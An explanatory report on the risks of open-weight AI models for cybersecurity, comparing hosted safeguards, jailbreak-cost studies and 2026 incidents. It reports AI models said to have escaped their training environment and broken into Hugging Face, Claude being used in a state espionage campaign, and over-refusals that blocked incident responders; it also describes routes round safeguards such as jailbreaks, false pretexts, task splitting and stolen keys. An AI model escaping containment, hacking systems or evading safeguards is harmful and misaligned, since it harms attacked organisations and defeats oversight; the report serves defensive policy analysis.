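# Deployment safeguards, early access for defenders, and the risk of releasing open-weight AI models

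## Open weights, hosted access and marginal risk

A company that has trained an AI model can let other people use it in two basic ways. It can keep the model on its own servers and take requests through an app or an API (a channel through which other programs send requests), which is called a hosted or closed model. Or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download, run and change the model, which is called an open-weight model. The choice matters most when the model has abilities that are as useful to criminals and hostile states as to everyone else, such as breaking into computers.

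The developer of a hosted model can limit misuse with deployment safeguards. It trains the model to refuse some requests, runs classifiers (separate programs that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones), watches for patterns of abuse, checks customers' identities and bans accounts. The developer of an open-weight model gives up most of these safeguards, but users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to their work and study how it functions, and security teams can run it on their own infrastructure without depending on a supplier. People disagree about how much protection hosting provides. They also disagree about how long that protection lasts, since open-weight models of similar ability have tended to appear within months.

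### What publishing the weights changes

A model's weights are the parameters it uses to turn an input into an output. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as holding what the model has learned. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion of them, according to the company's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026). At two bytes per parameter, they take up about 1.5 terabytes, which people can copy like any other data. Developers who publish weights usually keep back the training data and training code, so "open-weight" is a more accurate label than "open source". Outsiders can alter the finished model but can't rebuild it from scratch. That limit hardly matters for misuse, because attackers want the finished model.

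*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that distinguish open-weight models: more people get access, users can customise the model more deeply, they can run it locally, the developer cannot withdraw it after release, and the developer cannot monitor or moderate its use. Arguments about misuse rely mainly on customisation and the last two properties.

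Released weights are hard to recall. A hosting site such as Hugging Face, where most developers publish their weights, can remove a model's page. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes removal as a significant barrier to many casual misusers. It does little against a motivated person, who can look for a copy that somebody else has saved or reposted. Copies accumulate quickly. On 6 September 2026, nine days after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, the model's page showed 410,074 downloads in the past month, though one organisation can account for many downloads. Other users had by then posted 37 compressed versions and three retrained ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, calls such releases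 one-directional because nobody can close an open model, whereas a company that waits can still open its model later.

A developer also loses monitoring when it releases a model's weights. When someone runs the model on their own hardware, no request passes through the developer's servers. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the developer also sees nothing by default when users rent general cloud machines or use companies that specialise in serving open models. The specialised hosts at least know which models they serve, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them, but an attacker who wants privacy can avoid them. As Tse and colleagues note, developers can no longer spot patterns of abuse or trace an incident to its source, so a lack of reported misuse is weaker evidence of safety for an open-weight model than for a hosted one.

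Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of one's own choosing. A hospital can use it to adapt a model to medical notes, but others can use it to remove the model's refusals. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, distinguishes two kinds of safeguard in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. Monitoring, classifiers and bans work only while the developer controls access. Refusal training remains part of the model when its weights are released, but a person who holds the weights can often undo it easily. Some hosted models have a smaller version of this problem because their developers sell fine-tuning as a service.

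Licence terms don't reliably prevent prohibited uses of open-weight models. Meta's Llama licence prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adapted Llama.

### Between full restriction and full release

Developers can choose from more than two levels of access. Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven, some of which concern data and code. The five arrangements below cover most of what matters for misuse. One of them, delayed weights, is a sequence of two arrangements.

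| Arrangement | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | Everything, including shutting the model down | Google's Flamingo |
| Vetted access | People and organisations the developer has approved | Choose users, watch use, change safeguards, withdraw the model | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Public app or API | Anyone who can open an account | Filter requests, watch use, ban accounts, withdraw the model | Claude 4 |
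| Delayed weights | Selected users at first, then anyone | All of the above until the publication date | GLM-5.3 |
| Immediate weights | Anyone, from the first day | Offer advice and newer versions | DeepSeek R1 |

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, treats access to models as a spectrum with one break, at the point where the public can download the weights. Before that point, a developer can respond to a mistake by tightening a filter or revoking access. Afterward, the developer can only hope that users adopt the corrected version, which attackers have no reason to do.

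A single hosted model can also fall into two rows. In October 2026, the American developer Anthropic began offering approved security professionals its most capable models with fewer blocking classifiers, in three tiers of access, while the ordinary restrictions still applied to other customers.

All the hosted arrangements assume that the weights stay secret. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they report research indicating that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. A thief could do anything with the model that an open release would allow, but the model would not have had the testing that a responsible developer does before releasing weights.

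### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets somebody do what its makers meant to prevent, such as reading another user's files. An exploit is the working code or method that turns the flaw into an attack, and developing one can take a lot of work. In one case in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found several vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. It then chained them into an exploit that let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. Researchers test the two skills with separate benchmarks. CyberGym measures how well a model finds known vulnerabilities, and ExploitBench measures how well it develops exploits for real ones.

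A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers don't yet know about, so they have had zero days to fix it. Mythos Preview found one that had been for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

A patch is a code change that removes a flaw. It protects a machine only once someone installs it, so attackers still use vulnerabilities that developers fixed long ago. Discovering a flaw is also not enough by itself for either side, because defenders still need to get a patch to users and attackers still need a working exploit before that happens.

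### Risk compared with what?

If a new open-weight model can build exploits, some attacker will presumably use it to do so. But a developer deciding whether to publish also needs to consider whether attackers already have other tools that are just as good. Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging releases by their marginal risk, which is how much an open-weight model raises the risk to society from deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies such as web search already make possible.

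*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, lists six steps for assessing marginal risk. An analyst specifies the threat (who would attack whom, and how), works out how large the risk is without the open model, and identifies existing defences. The analyst then provides evidence that the release adds risk, assesses how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to the research of the time, they found that most studies had skipped steps and that there was too little evidence to characterise the marginal risk of most kinds of misuse. They thought the marginal risk was low for automated vulnerability detection, but they were writing in February 2024 about models of Llama 2's generation, and they expected the answer to change as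 capabilities and defences changed.

The hard part of estimating the marginal risk of an open release is choosing the baseline. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that builds exploits exactly as well as a hosted model already on sale. The release gives every attacker a new ability if the hosted model's safeguards stop all of them, but adds very little if the safeguards stop no one. Estimating the marginal risk therefore requires knowing how well hosted safeguards work, and against whom. Zhang adds that analysts need a shared baseline for such comparisons, which is often difficult to establish.

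A second problem, which Bengio and colleagues warn about, is that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases into a large one, even if each looks acceptable when it happens. As a hypothetical example, if each new open-weight model raised a certain risk by 10 per cent over the model before it, the risk after eight releases would be 2.14 times what it was at the start, yet the eighth developer could still truthfully report a marginal risk of 10 per cent. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools of two years ago, would reveal the doubling that a baseline updated with every release hides. Marginal risk can still be a reasonable measure for a single decision, but a series of individually sound decisions can produce a total risk that nobody would have chosen.

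### Sophisticated and opportunistic attackers

The answer depends on who is attacking. A sophisticated actor, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group, has the means to look for another route when one is blocked. An opportunistic actor attacks only if the capability is cheap and easy to obtain. These are the ends of a range, and Zhang uses six attributes to describe how attackers differ: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money, and how long they are prepared to persist. An attacker can be strong in one attribute and weak in another. A ransomware gang, for example, may have plenty of money but hardly any research skill.

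Two attackers might target a hospital that runs an old remote-login program with an unpatched vulnerability. The first, a nineteen-year-old who has never written an exploit, asks a hosted model for one. The model refuses, two rewordings fail, the developer bans the account, and the nineteen-year-old gives up. The second, an intelligence service with five exploit writers on staff, meets the same refusal, tries another model, and if that fails writes the code by hand in three weeks. The safeguard prevents the first attack but only delays the second. If another company then publishes the weights of an equally able model, and someone strips out its refusals and posts the result, the nineteen-year-old can get the exploit after all. The intelligence service would have got in anyway, but it saves three weeks and some risk of being noticed, which may matter a great deal in a particular operation.

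In this example, most of the risk added by the release comes from less skilled attackers. Tse and colleagues argue that the risk from the largest models is instead concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and retraining these models takes so much computing power and expertise. The hardware requirements are substantial. *GLM-5.3* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, gave 217 gigabytes as the minimum for that model, and only a heavily compressed copy could be so small. But anyone with a payment card can rent the machines, and Tse and colleagues themselves observe that a single modified copy can spread to many users. The hardware requirements therefore probably reduce the number of opportunistic attackers without eliminating them.

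### From April to August 2026

Two releases in 2026 put these distinctions to the test in cybersecurity. The dates are these:

- On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected companies and maintainers of critical software, under a programme it named Project Glasswing.
- On 16 June, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, the date given by CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
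- On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. It said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).
- On 28 August, the weights of GLM-5.3 went up on Hugging Face.

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab before the two-week delay had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. Concordia AI later wrote the risk framework with Z.ai, so Wagner is not a fully independent source. Axios reported that Z.ai also conceded it could not control how people modified or used the weights once they were public.

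GLM-5.3's weights were published 143 days after Mythos Preview was announced. Some of Anthropic's partners had somewhat longer to prepare, because they had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. Defender early access means giving selected defenders a model before others have a comparable one. The defenders' head start is the time during which they have a capability that attackers lack. AISI similarly describes the interval between closed and open models as time to prepare. Whether this interval was actually a head start, and whether it was worthwhile, depends on how much misuse the safeguards on hosted models prevented in the meantime, which attackers got past them, and what the defenders repaired before the weights were published.

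## What safeguards on hosted models block, and what they cost defenders

A request to a hosted model goes through several checks, each using different information. Suppose the nineteen-year-old from the hospital example opens an account with an American developer and asks for a working exploit against the hospital's remote-login program. OpenAI and Anthropic both layer their safeguards roughly as described below, though the details differ.

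### One request, layer by layer

A developer's first information about a user comes from the account, which includes an email address, a payment card and perhaps a company's name. For sensitive services, the developer can also require proof of identity. None of this reveals what the person wants the model for, and an ordinary account is weak evidence even of who the person is. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep two new models from foreign nationals. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut out every user, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Most users did not regain access until 1 July. A well-funded attacker can also buy access through an intermediary, so that the account is in somebody else's name. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists this among several ways around restriction.

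The model itself has learned from training examples to decline requests like this one. Its input includes the whole conversation, so it can refuse a third question that looks harmless but completes a dangerous first one. It can't check anything outside the conversation. If the nineteen-year-old claims to be the hospital's own security tester, the model has only that claim to judge by, and real testers make the same claim. In its account of how it classifies security requests, Anthropic says that legitimate exploit development differs from the harmful kind in who does the work and with what authorisation.

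Classifiers check the exchange from outside the model. An input classifier reads the request, while an output classifier scores the answer token by token (a token is a word or part of a word) as the model writes it, and can stop it partway. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of this kind built at Anthropic. An output classifier that reads only the answer can miss harm that depends on the question, so Anthropic's researchers later developed an "exchange" classifier that reads both together. The checks also cover files, web search results and anything else the model reads, so text that users never typed can trigger a block, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* warns. But a classifier judges one conversation at a time, so it has very little to detect when an attacker spreads a project over many innocent-looking conversations.

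Later monitoring is meant to catch that attacker. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from other companies' platforms, partly to find attacks spread across many requests. By the time a pattern shows up, the user already has the earlier answers. The developer also doesn't know what the user did with those answers or asked a rival's model.

If the evidence of misuse is serious enough, the developer acts against the account. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes automated and human review based on severity and repeat behaviour. OpenAI may block an answer, send the user's prompts to a weaker model, or refer the case for enforcement. A banned user can try to open another account, so bans are only about as effective as the identity checks at sign-up.

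The last layer is repairing weaknesses once they are found. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way to prompt Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The report prompted the government's order. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that many of them could identify the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new classifier. The work took about two weeks. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Because every request runs through systems the developer controls, a repair like this takes effect for all users at once. A developer can only repair weaknesses it knows about, so Anthropic invites outside researchers to submit jailbreaks.

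### What the classifiers stop

The most detailed measurements of any single layer come from Anthropic's own studies of its classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These studies focus on the universal jailbreak, a way of asking that gets detailed answers to nearly every dangerous question in a field. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice would need one, because making a weapon takes many steps, a single leaked answer covers only one of them, and a novice can't tell whether that answer is right.

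Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version of their classifier system, with rewards of up to $15,000. By the researchers' estimate, the attackers spent more than 3,000 hours on ten forbidden questions. No one got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives, though attackers did extract some harmful information. That version refused far more harmless requests than later ones, so the team built a more lenient system and tested it with automated evaluations. With the new classifiers, the model refused over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts that the team had kept out of the training data, compared with 14 per cent without them. The lenient system raised the refusal rate in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 per cent. However, the 3,000 hours of attacks were on the early version and the low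 refusal rate was measured on the lenient one, so the study doesn't show that a single system can both withstand that much attack and refuse few harmless requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) partly fills that gap. Its largest reduction in compute came from a probe, which uses numbers the guarded model already produces internally as it writes. At each token, the probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up to score how harmful the exchange looks. The system averages the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word can't get an exchange flagged. The researchers estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. When the probe's score passes a threshold, as it did for 5.5 per cent of traffic, a full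 classifier also examines the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier.

Red-teamers, whom a developer asks to attack its system, tried to break four designs with eight forbidden questions each. Cunningham and colleagues counted a weakness as high-risk if it let red-teamers get answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

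| Design | High-risk weaknesses found | Attack queries | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output pair | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final design refused about one ordinary request in 2,000, and in about 1,700 hours of attacks nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. The evidence that it saves computing is stronger than the evidence that it is more robust. If it had been as weak as the older pair, 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 high-risk weaknesses on average, and the red-teamers would still have found one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The paper compares its 0.05 per cent refusal rate with the 0.38 per cent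 that Sharma and colleagues reported. But its own version of the older pair refused only 0.073 per cent of requests, so most of that improvement didn't come from the new parts.

Outside evidence on cybersecurity is less detailed. The nonprofit SaferAI gave Claude Opus 4.7 and the open-weight GLM-5.2 a set of offensive hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the benchmark on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026). That is close to complete protection against an opportunistic attacker who asks plainly. It is weaker evidence of protection against someone who disguises the request, and the unfinished benchmark gives no score for what Opus 4.7 could do if it complied.

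*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about disguised requests. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, but failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers have an interest in the result because they work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer. More determined attackers have done better against hosted models than these tests suggest.

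### One model in two forms

Few people need detailed answers about nerve agents for their work, so a weapons classifier can be strict without obstructing many legitimate users. In cybersecurity, defenders' ordinary work looks a lot like attackers' work. OpenAI concedes that no system can guarantee to prevent all cyber misuse without severely harming defensive work. Anthropic addressed this problem on 9 June 2026 by releasing one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was available to anyone, while Claude Mythos 5, which has the cyber safeguards lifted, went only to vetted defenders in Project Glasswing.

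When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answers it. At launch this was Claude Opus 4.8. The same happens when they detect distillation, which means training a rival model on Fable 5's answers. SC Media reported that the check has two stages, a screen of the model's internal activity and then a classifier, the same basic arrangement that Cunningham and colleagues tested. Anthropic's apps switch models automatically and notify the user. API customers get a refusal unless they have set up the fallback themselves.

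With the fallback, an attacker can still get whatever Opus 4.8 would provide, subject to that model's own safeguards. This fits the idea of marginal risk, because Anthropic is trying to withhold what Fable 5 adds to the models already on sale. Anthropic's cybersecurity rules follow similar reasoning and sort requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
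| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, evading security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, block a large fraction as a precaution |
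| Benign | Log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

"Dual use" here means useful to both attackers and defenders. These rules can block legitimate users in two ways. The block on a penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own systems, is intentional, while an analyst whose log files trigger the classifier is blocked by mistake (a false positive). Anthropic deliberately accepts many false positives by setting the threshold so that only requests that look very clearly safe can pass. It calls the extra blocked requests a safety margin, and made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

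Anthropic's own tests suggest that the blocks work on undisguised requests. With the fallback off, so that flagged requests failed, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks. An outside partner sent it single harmful requests, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. Participants in a bug bounty, which rewards people for finding weaknesses, found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, though AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test.

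The effect on users is harder to state, because it depends on who is using the model. Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5 per cent of sessions involved a fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the DeepLearning.AI newsletter *The Batch*, reported that independent testers found more. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, saw fallbacks on about 8 per cent of its tasks. Fable 5 refused about 35 per cent of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, which tests models on long computer tasks. Vals AI, another testing company, recorded refusals on nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity. Counting refusals as failures cut Fable 5's score from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

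These figures are consistent because most people who use a general assistant never ask about exploits or viruses. An average over all sessions can therefore make the safeguards look mild even when a security team finds the model nearly unusable for its main work. Commey recommends that reviewers of the safeguards shipped with an open-weight model measure separately how much those safeguards deter misuse and how much they hinder legitimate work. The same advice suits hosted models, and the second measurement should cover the professions most affected as well as the average customer.

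Anthropic has since reduced some of the burden on legitimate users. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards blocked almost all biology requests. Anthropic retrained the biology classifier in August 2026. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model then fell by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug development. Its successor, Fable 5.1, has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin because the new model had greater cyber abilities.

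Progress in cybersecurity seems to have been slower. Anthropic tells users of both models on its help page to expect high fallback rates even on routine security tasks. Its billing also suggests that false positives are more common in cybersecurity than in some other areas. As of September 2026, Anthropic charged for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers blocked before any answer, on the grounds that false positives were rarest there, but it did not charge for those blocked by its cybersecurity classifiers.

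### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 Hugging Face's security team ran into these false positives during a real attack on part of the company's production systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that used two flaws in the company's data-processing code to run commands on one of its machines. The intruder then took control of the machine, collected passwords and keys for the company's cloud systems, and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. An automated agent did all this through many thousands of separate actions, from a swarm of short-lived computing environments.

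Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses language models to separate real alarms from routine noise. The company closed the two flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets, but the company found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site.

To work out what had happened, the team needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first sent the log to leading hosted models through their commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which were full of live attack commands and exploit code. According to a DeepLearning.AI article, *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026), the models were Claude Opus and Claude Fable. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 classify log analysis and incident response as benign uses, so at least the Fable blocks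 look like false positives. The classifiers probably blocked the requests because they examine everything the model reads, and attack commands look the same whether an investigator or an attacker submits them.

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials that the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours rather than the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the credentials in the log on the company's own systems. It advised other defenders to choose and vet, before an incident, a capable model that they can run themselves.

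On 21 July, the American company OpenAI announced that two of its own models had broken into Hugging Face, according to *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026). One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. Joshua Saxe, a former technical lead for AI security at Meta, told ChinaTalk that the models had escaped from the environment in which OpenAI was training them. They weren't working for a customer who had got past OpenAI's safeguards, so the break-in doesn't show how well those safeguards stop attackers.

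The incident shows that hosted safeguards can lock out a legitimate team during an emergency, but it doesn't show that GLM-5.2 was the better tool. That would require giving the same log to GLM-5.2, to a hosted model with its cyber safeguards lifted, and to human analysts, then comparing their speed and mistakes. Nobody reported such a comparison. "Hours instead of days" is Hugging Face's estimate against its usual pace, and any sufficiently able model that accepted the log might have achieved the same. The company didn't report how much time it lost to the blocked requests, or whether the delay made the damage worse. It is also unusual in having the staff and machines to set up a large model at short notice, and most hospitals lack them.

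### Would open models serve defenders better?

Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, drew a stronger conclusion. He wrote that "The guardrails actually impaired defensive security" and that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle. Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports in Fortune the case for open models made by Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive. He argued that during an incident, a team can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or get its account flagged. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he said. He added that attackers already use agents without guardrails, so defenders need the same capabilities, and that open source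 is the fastest way to get these to everyone, including those outside the biggest companies. He has also said that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. His business depends on open models, and he had opposed restrictions on them before the attack.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that last claim overstated. He thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because attackers adapt faster than their targets. For example, a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

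Papadatos's reply disputes the idea that equal access leads to equal benefit, but it doesn't rebut the complaint about refusals. In Papadatos's illustration, a ransomware crew and a hospital get a new open-weight model on the same day, and whoever puts it to use first gains more. Hugging Face could use such a model almost at once, so its experience is a poor guide to how the hospital would fare. But Papadatos offers no measurements, and Saxe reads the record differently. By Saxe's account, defenders had used AI to fix tens of thousands of vulnerabilities, while attackers still relied mostly on deceiving people and on bugs that were already public. He concluded that the US government should have let Anthropic and OpenAI release their strongest models sooner. That would have widened access to hosted models, so his evidence is a stronger argument against long delays than for publishing weights.

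Much of Delangue's complaint could also be met without publishing anything. Better classifiers would let more log files through, and Anthropic lets security teams with a legitimate defensive purpose apply for looser restrictions on its Opus models. But a team that hasn't applied before an attack may not get approval in time. Nor can any classifier give defenders the privacy that Hugging Face got from running GLM-5.2 itself. A hosted model has to receive the log, including stolen credentials, to analyse it, and Anthropic would keep that material for 30 days for its most capable models.

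## How far attackers get past hosted safeguards

Hugging Face's investigators got around a refusal by switching models. An attacker can also lie to the hosted model, open an account under a false name, steal another customer's account or pay a criminal for access. Each of these methods gets past some safeguards, but most leave the others in place.

### The main routes

Anyone with an account can try a jailbreak. An opportunistic attacker can copy one posted online, but developers tend to block those once they circulate widely. Finding a new one for a well-defended model takes skill, time or many automated attempts.

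False and stolen accounts get around identity checks, regional restrictions and bans. An API key, the string of characters a program uses to log in to a developer's service, is often the easiest thing to steal. Customers leave keys exposed in public code and mobile apps, so a thief may not have to break into anything. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the thief can sell the key or run an attack at the owner's expense, and that the developer sees the activity under the owner's name. But a stolen key normally gives access to the same safeguarded model its owner uses, so the thief still faces refusals and classifiers. A key belonging to a vetted defender would be worth much more to a thief because it would come with looser restrictions.

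Resellers collect accounts in bulk and sell access to them. This suits buyers who have money but little skill, or who live where the developer offers no service. Buyers also take a risk. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap access to Claude but sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' login details.

Stealing the weights would get past all the hosted safeguards at once, but probably only the best-resourced attackers could do it. An attacker who only wants access to an unreleased model can try to get it through the companies that test the model or build on it. One Russian-speaking criminal, who had earlier broken into hotel-booking platforms, attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed, according to Anthropic.

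### How much effort a jailbreak takes

The best comparison between developers is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the nonprofit research group FAR.AI. In July 2026, the researchers ran the same attacks on four leading hosted models. They collected 67 techniques, most adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums, and tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 guided by experts. The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. The researchers called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75 per cent of the requests in at least one of these areas.

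| Model | Universal among 1,000 random combinations | Universal among 500 expert-guided combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

FAR.AI's shorter account, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives the $14,000 figure and puts the cost for Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards alone at $24. These estimates exclude the work of building a toolkit, because they assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's. They also assume a random search, and a skilled attacker would do much better. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 46 per cent of expert-guided combinations were universal, compared with 1.8 per cent of random ones.

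The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are harder to interpret. If 0.3 per cent of all combinations worked against a model, a random sample of 1,000 would include none of them about one time in twenty. Timm and colleagues count more than 100 million possible combinations, so that rate could mean hundreds of thousands of working jailbreaks. This is less likely because 500 expert-guided attempts also failed, but the researchers did not test a powerful class of attack in which a program keeps revising its prompts based on the target's responses.

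The UK's AI Security Institute uses both automated attacks and expert staff to test safeguards. By the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But between two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to get answers about biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The expert used a publicly known weakness for the first model but needed a new jailbreak for the second. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

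The seven-hour figure is for one of the most heavily defended subjects. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who heads the institute's attack team, put the time at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. By May 2026, cybersecurity safeguards seemed harder to get past, at least at OpenAI. Davies and his team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). This is the most recent figure, but getting hacking tips may be easier than finding a universal jailbreak, so it doesn't establish that cyber safeguards have caught up with biological ones.

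More capable models don't necessarily have better safeguards. Using data from a public attack competition, the UK AI Security Institute found that models' general ability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in their resistance to attack. The institute attributes most of the differences to how much work developers put into their defences. Results for two versions of Grok are consistent with that. Experts working with Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in every other area they found about as many in the newer model, or more.

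Because safeguards vary between models, an attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can take the same request to Grok 4.5. But a weakly guarded model is a substitute only if it has the capability the attacker wants, and the safeguard tests didn't measure whether the answers would have led to a successful attack.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known case of real misuse involved Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting Claude write and run software. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in the tool in mid-September 2025. According to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded despite Claude's safeguards.

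Anthropic said it was highly confident that a state-sponsored group was responsible, but its report doesn't set out the evidence. MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of attackers' methods, more cautiously describes the actor as "likely" China-linked.

The operators chose the targets and built software that divided each attack into small jobs for several copies of Claude. Claude scanned a target's systems, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits and tested them. A person then reviewed the findings and decided whether to proceed. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes. In another, Claude took two to six hours to copy and sort a company's database, and the operator needed five to twenty minutes. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and that people made perhaps four to six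 important decisions in each hacking campaign.

Claude made the operators' work faster but less reliable. Its results sometimes included passwords that didn't work, or public information presented as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check them. Most of their other tools were ordinary open-source security programs.

The group got past Claude's training by lying about who they were and what the work was for. Each job also looked legitimate by itself. The sustained volume of activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its cyber classifiers and began building systems to give earlier warning.

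The response came too late for some victims. Anthropic found evidence that the group had handed other teams its continuing access to the victims' networks, and banning a Claude account doesn't remove a back door already in place. The company also didn't report how long the group had been operating before September, so outsiders can't tell how quickly Anthropic's monitoring detected it.

### Other attackers in 2026

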